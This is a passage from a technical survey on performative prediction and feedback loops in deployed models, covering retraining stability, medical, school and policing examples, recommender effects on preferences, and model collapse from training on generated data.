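When the distribution map is continuous and ρ is above 1, a stable model exists under mild conditions, but retraining may circle around it or move away. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete in general. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own) in a general game. Computer scientists think it unlikely that any efficient algorithm exists for such problems.

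The proof uses a very simple kind of loop. Let the loss be half the squared distance between the model x and the data point z, and let the population respond to x with z = g(x). Retraining then replaces x with g(x), so a stable model is a fixed point of g. Now take any hard fixed-point problem T and set

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x)

For any λ above 0, g has the same fixed points as T. A small λ makes each step short and keeps ρ close to 1, so finding a fixed point can be hard even when the loop is only slightly too strong for the convergence theorem. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the problem remains hard when g is a linear function plus a constant.

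A rough answer becomes hard to find only when ρ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin, while a very precise one becomes hard to find almost as soon as ρ passes 1. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that, for some of these loops, any method that gets its information from retraining needs exponentially many rounds.

These are worst-case results for models with many parameters. With one parameter and a continuous response, a developer can find a stable model by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Developers can also lower ρ by penalizing large parameters, which increases γ. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty large enough to push ρ below 1 may remove the meaningful equilibria along with the instability.

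### Mixing several models

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the institution choose at random among several models. A *stable mixture* is a set of models, each with a probability, where no single model would have had a lower average loss than the mixture on the data the mixture produced. The mixture is δ-stable if no single model would have lowered that loss by more than δ.

In the extreme school, choosing 0 half the time and 1 half the time is not stable, because every prediction is wrong and the average loss is 1, while a constant prediction of 0.5 would have had a loss of 0.25 on the same outcomes. If the school instead retrains each time on all its past data rather than on the latest batch, each prediction is the average of the outcomes so far. Starting from 0, the predictions run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.429 and so on, approaching 0.5. Outcomes still alternate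 between 0 and 1, but an equal mixture of all these models gets closer to being stable, and in this example its loss also approaches the optimum.

Their general result uses *no-regret learning*. A learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps this figure growing more slowly than T, so the average regret per round goes to zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that an equal mixture of the T models such an algorithm deploys is δ-stable on average, with

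δ = Regret(T)/T

This holds for any distribution map, including one with jumps, because the guarantees for no-regret algorithms hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data used to score it. A population that reacts to predictions is one such opponent, and it is usually less hostile than the worst case. The rest of the proof shows that the differences between observed and expected losses average out to zero, because each data point is a fresh draw from the current model's distribution.

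Gradient descent, the standard training method of taking small steps to reduce the loss, is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is convex, meaning that the loss never curves downwards as θ changes. Farina and Perdomo think this explains why common training methods do not usually produce runaway loops. The explanation is only partial, because the guarantee covers the mixture of all past models, while many companies deploy only the latest one. A mixture also has a social drawback, since two students with identical records can receive different predictions.

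Farina and Perdomo extend the proof to several institutions that affect each other's data, and to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. The second extension drops the assumption of no memory but has a weaker conclusion. It compares the learner with one fixed model on the data that actually appeared, and does not establish what data would have appeared if that model had been deployed.

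No-regret learning can need a very large number of deployments. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (September 2026), Farina and Perdomo point out that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method deploys a model, uses the new data to estimate which direction would reduce the loss, and discards the part of the parameter space that lies the other way. It then repeats these steps with a model from the remaining part. When that part is small enough, the method calculates the probability for each model in the mixture without further deployments.

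For a model with d parameters, the method needs about d log(1/δ) deployments. With ten parameters and δ = 0.001, that is about 70, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Gradient descent on a general convex loss needs about 1/δ², or a million for the same δ. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better than theirs when δ is small compared with 1/d. If ρ is at most 1, the average of the models in their mixture is also stable, so the institution can deploy that one model instead of drawing from the mixture at random.

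The advantage disappears for very large models. With a billion parameters, the same formula gives about seven billion deployments. The method also requires a convex loss, which neural networks generally lack. Farina and Perdomo give an example with a non-convex loss in which no mixture is close to stable. Deploying any model in this example produces the data on which that model's loss is highest, so some other model always does better by at least 0.25.

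### Stability and good outcomes

A stable model can be the worst one available. In the coin example, suppose the feature has no effect of its own (μ = 0) but the prediction has a strong one (ε = 0.8). A model with θ = 0.5 predicts heads with certainty when X = 1 and tails with certainty when X = −1. Each prediction comes true 90% of the time, so the model's performative risk is 0.10. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.8 each time, so θ falls to 0.4 and then 0.32, while the risk rises to 0.154 and then 0.189. As the theorem guarantees, the sequence converges, in this case to a model that predicts a 50% chance of heads for every toss. That model is stable and perfectly calibrated, but its risk of 0.25 is the highest of any θ between −0.5 and 0.5.

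Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that this can happen whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, and that the stable model can be worse than the optimal one by any amount. They compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own views confirmed without learning whether those views make sense outside it. Perdomo and colleagues had earlier shown that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss changes slowly with the data and ε is small relative to γ. Miller and colleagues argue that in many settings this bound on the distance is too loose to rule anything out.

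Calibrated predictions can still be uninformative. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that an algorithm can efficiently find calibrated predictions however outcomes respond to them, as long as the predictions leave people's features unchanged. This answers Morgenstern's doubt about whether accurate forecasts are possible. But the paper also shows that such predictions can match the outcome probabilities exactly, for every group, and still explain none of the variation between people, like the 50% forecast for the coin.

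Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for rankings. It considers a platform where a click depends 90% on how prominently an item is displayed and 10% on the item's quality. Repeated retraining can still end up ranking items by quality, because quality stays the same from round to round while the influence of the first ranking fades. If each new score is 0.9 times the old score plus 0.1 times quality, an initial error falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. Hardt shows that, with suitable adjustments to training, retraining can recover the quality order even when the influence of display is arbitrarily strong. However, only the order is reliable, and the scores may be far from the true values.

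Finding the optimal model takes more information than finding a stable one. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that developers can check a model's stability using only the data it produces, but to check that it is optimal they must know how every other model would change the data. Miller and colleagues propose estimating the distribution map first, then choosing the model that does best under that estimate. In the original coin example, someone who knew that the response was linear could do this with two deployments. With θ = 0, heads comes up 70% of the time when X = 1, and with θ = 0.25 it comes up 75% of the time. The slope gives ε = 0.2, and the formula gives an optimum of 0.333. If the assumed form of the response is wrong, the calculated optimum will be wrong.

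Even an optimal model is optimal only for the loss its developers chose. Suppose heads means a borrower repays a loan. Without a model, borrowers with X = −1 repay 30% of the time. The optimal model predicts 17% for them, which lowers their repayment rate to 23%, and the lower rate reduces the model's prediction error. Perdomo notes that developers who care about the outcome itself can put it in the loss function, for example by counting each repayment as a gain.

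## How strong is this effect in medicine, schools and search?

Whether retraining settles on a stable model depends on how strongly outcomes respond to predictions. Researchers have measured this response directly for search rankings and for dropout warnings in schools. In medicine and policing, most of the evidence comes from simulations and hypothetical examples.

A feedback loop requires that a model change outcomes and that the changed outcomes become data for the model or its successor. A measured effect on outcomes establishes only the first of these.

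### Search rankings

Users act on a search ranking by clicking. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that rearranged their search results. Before each results page appeared, the extension randomly chose to leave it alone, swap two of the top three results, hide ads and shopping boxes, or combine these changes. It recorded about 57,000 clicks over five months, nearly all of them on Google. Because the arrangements were random, differences in clicks between them show the effect of the arrangement rather than of the search or the user.

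On Google, users clicked the top result 43% of the time in its usual place and 24% of the time when it was swapped with the second result, so it lost 44% of its clicks with no change in content. It lost more than half when it dropped two places. On pages with a shopping box, it lost 66% from the combined effect of dropping one place and the presence of ads and boxes. The participants were a convenience sample, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone, but the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the UK.

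In every arrangement, the top result got the most clicks. Judged by clicks alone, each of these orders would seem justified, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe them all as close to performatively stable. Relevance still mattered, since Google's usual first result got more clicks at the top than the second or third result did when the extension moved either one there.

The extension made only mild changes, so its effects are lower bounds on what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *performative power*, the largest average change in people's outcomes that a platform could cause by changing its algorithm. The experiment changed what participants saw in their browsers but did not test the return path from their clicks to Google's later rankings.

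### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

In 2012 Wisconsin's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which predicts whether each student in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. It labels about 11% of students high-risk, and high-school counsellors use the predictions to decide which new students to help first. If the help works, more of the high-risk students graduate and the warnings look less accurate.

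*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) estimates the effect of the high-risk label by comparing students near the cutoff, because students with different labels generally differ in many other ways too. The system adds a margin of about 0.03 to a student's predicted chance of graduating and applies the label if the result is below 0.785. Students just above and just below this cutoff are nearly alike except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates there is an estimate of the label's effect. This method is called a *regression discontinuity design*.

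Labeling a student high-risk rather than moderate-risk had an estimated effect of 4.8 percentage points on the chance of graduating on time (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimated effect of a moderate-risk label rather than a low-risk one was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect.

The system's predictions were also much too pessimistic. Among white students given about a 35% chance of graduating, for example, about 80% graduated. The label effect of about 5 points is far too small to explain this 45-point gap, unless the labels helped students far below the cutoff much more than those near it.

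Here graduation outcomes do feed back into the model, but slowly. Each year the department trains new models on the five latest cohorts whose graduation outcomes it knows. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on data from students who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 through 2015–16. The first available scores date from 2013–14, so warnings could have affected three of those five cohorts. The latest of the three received its scores five years before the 2020–21 model was used.

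Predictions may have larger effects when they come with a clear plan for helping people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. That is the effect of the whole programme, including the advice, and not of the predictions alone. The paper also describes a large pilot of a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers. Caseworkers largely ignored the tool, and a prediction can start a feedback loop of this kind only if someone acts on it.

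### An accurate model that harms patients

Doctors act on predictions by giving or withholding treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer cancer patients palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best prognosis. But fast-growing tumours, which have the worst prognosis, respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

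Suppose a hospital has 50 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy doesn't change survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, but raises it from 30% to 50% for those with fast-growing ones. The hospital used to treat everyone, but now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%.

| Tumour | Predicted survival | Actual survival before deployment | Treated after deployment? | Actual survival after deployment |
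|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | Yes | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 50% | No | 30% |

Ten more patients die, yet the model's AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because withholding treatment has widened the difference between the two groups. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half.

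Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC cannot fall in a case like this if the treatment helps some patients and harms none. In their simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually large treatment effects. The AUC can also fall because a policy is working, as when doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and give them an effective treatment that nobody received before. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might keep the harmful model and withdraw the useful one.

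The radiotherapy model becomes miscalibrated after deployment, since it still predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 30% of them survive. However, a model that led doctors to save more patients would also become miscalibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then for every group of patients either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment didn't affect the outcome. Good calibration after deployment is therefore a sign that the model has not changed outcomes, rather than evidence that it is helping.

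These proofs cover a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody. The study used no patient data, so it shows that this kind of harm is possible but not how common it is.

### Retraining on treated patients

In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would no longer reveal the problem after retraining. A model trained on the new records would predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which is correct as long as the hospital withholds treatment. The hospital would then keep withholding it, and retraining again would produce the same model.

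*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, with percentages chosen for illustration. A model predicts 9% survival for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, so these patients die without it. The retrained model then predicts 0% survival. Improvements in ECMO might have raised such patients' chances in the meantime, but the hospital would have no records showing this.

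When treatment works, retraining can cause the opposite problem. In the hospital readmissions example, the new model may stop flagging the patients who need help. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that such updates can remove useful signals from a model.

The size of the distortion depends on what doctors do after an alert. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulates this for a published clinical model with an original AUC of 0.86, varying how often an alert leads to extra treatment and how often the treatment prevents the bad outcome. If each happens half the time, a quarter of the bad outcomes expected among flagged patients will be missing from the records.

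At least one health service has faced this return path in practice. Scotland uses a score called SPARRA to predict emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, which presents version 4, notes that family doctors could already see version 3 and might have acted on it. Some admissions that version 3 predicted may therefore be missing from the data for version 4.

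### Evidence from doctors' own predictions

Doctors' own prognoses can also be self-fulfilling, and there is more patient data on these. According to *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*, the most common cause of death among resuscitated patients in hospital is withdrawal of life support after a prediction of poor brain recovery. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* explains that wrong predictions are hard to find because the patient dies before anyone can see the mistake.

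*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,391 patients who were comatose after resuscitation. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. Experts who reviewed these deaths thought that 913 of the patients (64%) had some chance of recovery. The experts were judging what might have happened, and "some chance" can be small, so 913 is not an estimate of avoidable deaths.

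Other evidence suggests that careful prognoses are seldom wrong. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports on a hospital that usually observed patients for at least seven days and combined several tests. Some patients stayed on life support despite poor test results, and none of them made an unexpected late recovery. These patients were not a random sample, but they provide outcomes that normally can't be observed because life support is withdrawn.

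Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, warn that future AI tools for judging whether treatment is futile could make the problem worse by learning from deaths that followed earlier predictions. The cardiac-arrest studies do not measure how any AI model affects survival.

### Predictive policing

Predictive policing is a well-known early example of a feedback loop, but the best-known evidence for the loop comes from models. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) imagine one officer who patrols two areas, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day someone draws a ball to decide where the officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

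Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime when it visits A and an 11% chance when it visits B. Visits to B add balls slightly more often, and each added ball makes another visit to B more likely. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of the patrols approaches 100%, even though B has only 52% of the crime. If the two crime rates are equal, the shares settle at a split that depends on the starting balls and early luck.

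This extreme result occurs only if all the data come from patrols. Residents also report crimes, wherever the officer is. With the same crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula assigns 62% of the patrols to B if discovered crimes have nine times the weight of reported ones, and 54% if the weights are equal. In this model, reports can make the distortion small but never remove it completely.

Ensign and colleagues build on a 2016 simulation by Lum and Isaac of PredPol, a commercial policing system. Lum and Isaac ran the real PredPol algorithm on crime records from Oakland and used public health data to estimate where drug users lived. When they added the crimes that simulated patrols would discover to the records, the algorithm kept sending patrols back to the same neighbourhoods. Neither study measured such a loop in a working police force.

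### Are the effects weak and smooth?

The early convergence theorem requires outcomes to respond to predictions weakly and without jumps. The response in Wisconsin appears to be weak on average. The label effects are also local: a student's outcome depends on the prediction made about that student. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this *outcome performativity*. One can therefore estimate the strength of the response by counting the students whose labels would change.

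The Wisconsin study had graduation outcomes for about 215,000 students. About 1,900 scored within 0.01 of the high-risk cutoff and about 2,700 within 0.01 of the moderate-risk cutoff. If a new model lowered every score by 0.01, roughly half of each group would move to a higher-risk label. About 75 more students would graduate, given the estimated effects of 4.8 percentage points for the high-risk label and 2.2 for the moderate-risk label. The average graduation rate would change by about 0.035 times the change in scores, or 0.1 times if both effects were at the top of their confidence intervals. The true ratio is probably somewhat higher in the districts that used the system, because the counts near the cutoffs exclude other districts. Even so, a loop this weak would settle quickly if each retraining matched the scores to the new graduation rates.

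The search effect is much larger, and no comparable estimate exists for the medical models described here. Outcomes for individuals can also change abruptly, since a tiny change in a score can swap two search results, change a student's label or make a patient lose a treatment. In Wisconsin, few students are close enough to a cutoff for these jumps to matter much on average, but the patients with fast-growing tumours all have the same score, so they all lose their treatment at the same time.

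## Do recommender systems change what their users choose and want?

A recommender selects which items to show, users can click only on what they see, and those clicks train the next version. Prominent items get more clicks, as in the Google experiment, so an item that was displayed prominently by chance can stay prominent.

Suppose a music service has 100 slots a day to divide between two new songs, A and B. Listeners like the songs equally and play each song half the time they see it. On the first day the service happens to give A 60 slots and B 40, so its log contains 30 plays of A and 20 of B.

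If the service then divides slots in proportion to the previous day's plays, A keeps its 60 slots indefinitely. But a service that shows only its highest-ranked songs exaggerates small leads. Dividing slots in proportion to the square of the plays imitates this effect. The second day's slots are then split 900 to 400, which gives A 69 slots. A gets 84 on the third day, 96 on the fourth and over 99 on the fifth. An even split is a fixed point of this loop, but any small lead grows each day.

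By the fifth day the log has *exposure bias*, meaning that A's plays reflect its slots rather than its quality. Listeners' choices have also become more alike, since nearly everyone who plays one of the two songs plays A. But nobody's taste has changed, and every listener would still play either song half the time.

Each of these three effects needs different evidence, though people often treat them as one. To detect exposure bias, researchers can change what people see and check whether their clicks change too. To show that a recommender makes choices more alike, they need a comparison group with a different recommender or none, because choices can also converge for other reasons, such as a hit film. To show a change in taste, they have to offer the same options in the same way to people who previously received different recommendations, and compare what they choose.

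*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a Netflix experiment that isolates the effect of exposure. Netflix randomly divided users into eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles from one category, such as films, in place of some others. Any difference in viewing during those weeks could come from exposure alone, so a test for changed taste would have to compare the groups after they had gone back to seeing the same recommendations.

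### Interests missing from the log

The music service could correct its log by dividing plays by slots, which gives 0.5 for both songs. This doesn't work for songs the service almost never shows, because it has too few reactions to them.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report an experiment that may have filled such a gap by accident. In 2022 one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random group of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week. The boost stopped once a clip had appeared in a user's feed, so it added at most one clip to a feed that typically contains about 400 videos a day.

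During the campaign, the treated group used the app 14.75% more at night than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. Night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Over those eight weeks, games also made up a 3.9% larger share of the treated group's recommendations than of the control group's, and books made up a 2.4% smaller share.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender rarely showed some users celebrity videos because it had underestimated their interest in them. Those users' reactions to the sleep clips revealed the interest, and retraining then moved their later feeds towards related material. On this account, the users' tastes stayed the same and the system learned more about them.

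The lasting change in the feeds is good evidence of a working return path, because users were assigned at random and the boost had ended. The evidence that the system had discovered an existing taste is weaker. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in share over the eight weeks, much less than games. A clip could also have given some people a new interest, or kept them up at an hour when they watch different things. The effect is also surprisingly large. Only 18% of the treated group received a sleep clip, against 2% of the control group, so the average implies that night use nearly doubled among people who received one because of the boost. Showing the clip to two groups and keeping one group's reactions out of the training data could test the explanation.

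### Variety within a person and across a population

A recommender can make each person's choices more varied while making different people's choices more alike. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four users who each consume a different item (A, B, C or D). If a recommender leads all four to consume A and B, each person consumes twice as many items as before, but the group as a whole consumes only two different items instead of four.

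Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated this kind of change over two years. They started from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers and retrained each recommender every simulated month. For each purchase, a simulated customer had a fixed probability, the *adoption rate*, of choosing from the recommender's list of 20 product categories. Otherwise the customer chose from a mixture of popular, familiar and new categories.

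They tested six algorithms and a plain bestseller list. The table compares full adoption with no adoption for the two algorithms that differed most. Concentration is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every category gets the same number of purchases and close to 1 when a few get nearly all of them. Similarity is the number of categories two customers both bought, divided by the number at least one of them bought, averaged over all pairs of customers.

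| Change from no adoption to full adoption | LightGCN | NeuMF |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of each customer's purchases | down 11% | down 35% |
| Concentration of all customers' purchases | up 28% | about the same |
| Similarity between customers | up 110% | down 33% |

LightGCN and NeuMF both spread each customer's purchases more evenly across categories. But LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories, so customers converged on them, while NeuMF increased purchases across the whole range of categories. NeuMF was also the most accurate algorithm compared, so in this simulation good predictions did not require making customers more alike.

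The effect also depends on what people choose from. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), the same team tested eight algorithms on Amazon purchases and on listening histories from the music site Last.fm. On the Amazon data, three algorithms more than doubled the similarity between users at full adoption. On Last.fm, where 366 listeners chose among 9,254 artists, no algorithm raised it by more than about 15%.

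This second simulation also followed individuals over time. At the end of the two years, their consumption was generally more even when adoption was higher, clearly so on Last.fm. But at every adoption rate, individuals' consumption became steadily more concentrated during the run. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the loop gradually narrows what people consume. However, this narrowing also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, where simulated users never follow a recommendation. At least part of it must therefore come from the rule for users' own choices, which draws 40% of their options from things they have already chosen.

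The measure of individual variety counts only items that the person has consumed, so someone who plays two artists equally often gets the same score as someone who plays fifty equally often. With one algorithm on Last.fm, the apparent gain in variety came from listeners spreading their plays more evenly over familiar music.

Simulated users also follow recommendations more closely than real ones do. At full adoption, everything they choose comes from the recommender's list, even if the list hardly changes for two years. Real customers can ignore the list or leave. Both simulations show the largest effects at full adoption, and on the Amazon data similarity rises most steeply as adoption nears 100%. According to an older estimate, nearly 35% of Amazon's sales originate from recommendations. At that rate, the simulated effects would be much smaller.

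### Field experiments on sales and listening

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports a two-week experiment with 1.1 million visitors to a large retailer's Canadian website. One group saw recommendations based on what other people who viewed the same item also viewed, another saw recommendations based on purchases, and a control group saw none. Both kinds of recommendation concentrated total sales on fewer product categories. Niche products sold more than in the control group, but popular products gained more, so niche products lost market share.

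In Lee and Hosanagar's two-week experiment, recommendations did not clearly change the variety of products each person bought, but the experiment provided little evidence about this because most buyers bought only one item. They found that recommendations led people to new kinds of products, but led similar people to the same ones.

On Spotify, Holtz and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their experiment, also two weeks long, covered 852,937 users who had never streamed a podcast there. One group saw a shelf of ten podcasts based on each user's music history, and the other saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country. Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the variety in each person's streams was 11.5% lower with personalisation, and differences between listeners were 6% greater.

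Personalisation also changed who listened, which could explain some of the drop in individual variety. Some people streamed a podcast only because the shelf was personalised, and they may have had narrower interests to begin with. Holtz and colleagues therefore made a separate estimate for people who would have streamed a podcast with either shelf, and found that personalisation lowered variety for them too.

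The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they used different baselines. The retailer compared recommendations with no recommendations, while Spotify compared personal recommendations with a popularity list. The list already pushes similar people towards the same ten podcasts, so replacing it with personal recommendations should make listeners differ more.

The effect also depends on the type of recommender. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes a randomised experiment at an online music store. Random recommendations increased the variety of total sales, and bestseller lists made no difference. Collaborative filtering, which uses the behaviour of similar customers, reduced variety.

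These experiments give better evidence than simulations about how real people respond, but little about what happens after many rounds. Spotify did not update its recommendations during the experiment, so the loop stayed open. The retailer retrained its system every three days, but on data from the whole site, including the 77% of visitors in the experiment who saw no recommendations. Their choices probably diluted any effect of the loop.

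### Evidence that users themselves change

Some of the Spotify results could reflect a change in what people want. Personalising the shelf on the home page increased podcast streams from that page, but also from the rest of the app, by 10.5%. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may affect what people look for on their own. A simpler explanation is that some listeners found a podcast on the home page and later returned to it through search or their library.

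*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid US users of the social network X to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. At the end, 4,965 people answered questions about their political views. The survey took place outside the feed, so it measured more than clicks on what the feed displayed.

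Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party loyalties and hostility towards the other party did not detectably change. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the conservative shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 55th percentile.

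The algorithm also led these users to follow more conservative activists. As a result, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. This feedback loop operates through the list of accounts a user follows and doesn't require retraining the algorithm. The algorithm shows an account, the user follows it, and the account's posts then appear in either feed.

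Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on opinions. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram also found no effect on political attitudes when researchers switched the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to people continuing to follow the accounts they found through the algorithm, so that switching it off does not undo its influence. If they are right, a null result does not rule out an earlier effect of the algorithm. But only 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed, which X users have to select themselves, and these people may react differently from those who accept the default.

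Even if the X result is correct, recommenders may not usually change tastes. The effects were small and came from one politically charged platform, and opinions about current events can shift with new information while deeper preferences stay the same. Studies of Google and YouTube found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which an algorithm shows people an ever narrower range of views. Some research attributes one-sided news reading mainly to users' own choices.

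Users' existing interests strongly affect what they see. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which a social media platform gave some users recommendations based on random preference profiles instead of their own. Exposure changed most for users with extreme preferences, so their normal feeds had depended heavily on their own profiles. However, platforms build these profiles from past behaviour, which may include reactions to earlier recommendations, so a profile alone cannot show how much of a preference the user had from the start.

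### Judging a system that changes the standard

If recommendations can change preferences, it becomes unclear which preferences a recommender should satisfy. Let r(π, u) measure how well recommender π satisfies preferences u, and let u_π be the preferences a person has after using π. Measuring satisfaction after the fact gives

r(π, u_π)

A recommender affects both what people are shown and the preferences used to score those recommendations, just as the model θ in performative risk affects both the predictions and the data used to evaluate them. It can therefore score well either by serving people's preferences or by changing them into preferences that are easier to serve.

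Suppose a service must choose between a jazz feed and a pop feed for one listener. The table shows how much the listener would enjoy each feed, out of 10, given the tastes they would have at different times.

| Tastes used as the standard | Jazz feed | Pop feed |
|---|---|---|
| Before using either feed | 6 | 4 |
| After the jazz feed | 7 | 3 |
| After the pop feed | 3 | 9 |
| After a random mix of music | 6 | 7 |

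The pop feed would beat the jazz feed on ordinary satisfaction scores, 9 to 7. But the listener comes to prefer whichever feed they are given, so asking them afterwards cannot show which feed was better.

One answer is to judge the service by the listener's original tastes, which favour jazz. The service then gets no credit for changing the listener, as in Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward predicted clicks. But this standard also counts against a service that helps someone discover music they come to love.

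Another answer is to use the tastes the person would have developed without the recommender's influence. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) approximates these with the tastes a person would have after random recommendations. In the example, this standard favours pop, because the listener comes to like pop after hearing a mixture. The standard allows for ordinary growth in taste, but random recommendations are not neutral. If nine-tenths of the catalogue is pop, most of them will be pop.

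The same paper proposes a way to apply these standards before deployment. A model learns from past behaviour how preferences respond to recommendations, then predicts the changes that a new recommender would cause. Training penalises the recommender for shifting preferences away from a set of "safe shifts", which designers define using standards such as users' original tastes or the tastes they would have after random recommendations. In simulations, penalised recommenders kept preferences much closer to the safe shifts than unpenalised ones did. The researchers used simulated users because checking the method requires knowing users' true preferences, and they chose a setting in which the recommender could gain by manipulating users.

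With real users, the result would depend on how well the model predicts changes in people. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes several ways to model these changes. One assumes *biased assimilation*, in which people move towards beliefs close to those they already hold. Others use theories from psychology or learn the pattern from data. If the model is wrong, the penalty could discourage harmless changes and miss harmful ones. The 2022 method also defines a preference as whatever drives a person's behaviour at the moment. This can differ from what the person wants in the long term, such as when they click on another video at 3 a.m. but wish the service hadn't kept them awake.

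## Does training on model-written data degrade later models?

A recommender's log records how people reacted to its recommendations, but text from a language model can become training data for later models with no human reaction attached. Developers may collect this text from the web or have a model write training examples. *Model collapse* is a loss of accuracy or variety caused by repeatedly training models on the outputs of earlier models. Researchers can easily produce it in experiments, but they disagree about how likely it is in practice.

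### Fitting the same curve again and again

The simplest generative model is a normal distribution, also called a Gaussian or bell curve. Suppose the song lengths in a catalogue follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A model estimates the mean and variance from n songs, then generates n new song lengths. Each later model does the same, using only the lengths generated by the model before it.

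The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean x̄:

s² = [(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²]/n

If one measured from the true mean μ instead, the expected value would be σ². Measuring from x̄ lowers the result by exactly (x̄ − μ)², which averages σ²/n. So

E[s²] = σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n)σ²

Each generation repeats this loss, so the expected variance after k generations is (1 − 1/n)ᵏσ². With n = 100, it falls to 37% of its original value after 100 generations and to under 1% after 500. This is the jazz-feed rule with a = 0.99 and b = 0, so the fixed point is a variance of zero.

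The 37% is an average over many possible runs, and a few runs with unusually high variance pull it up. In a typical run, the variance falls to about 13% after 100 generations.

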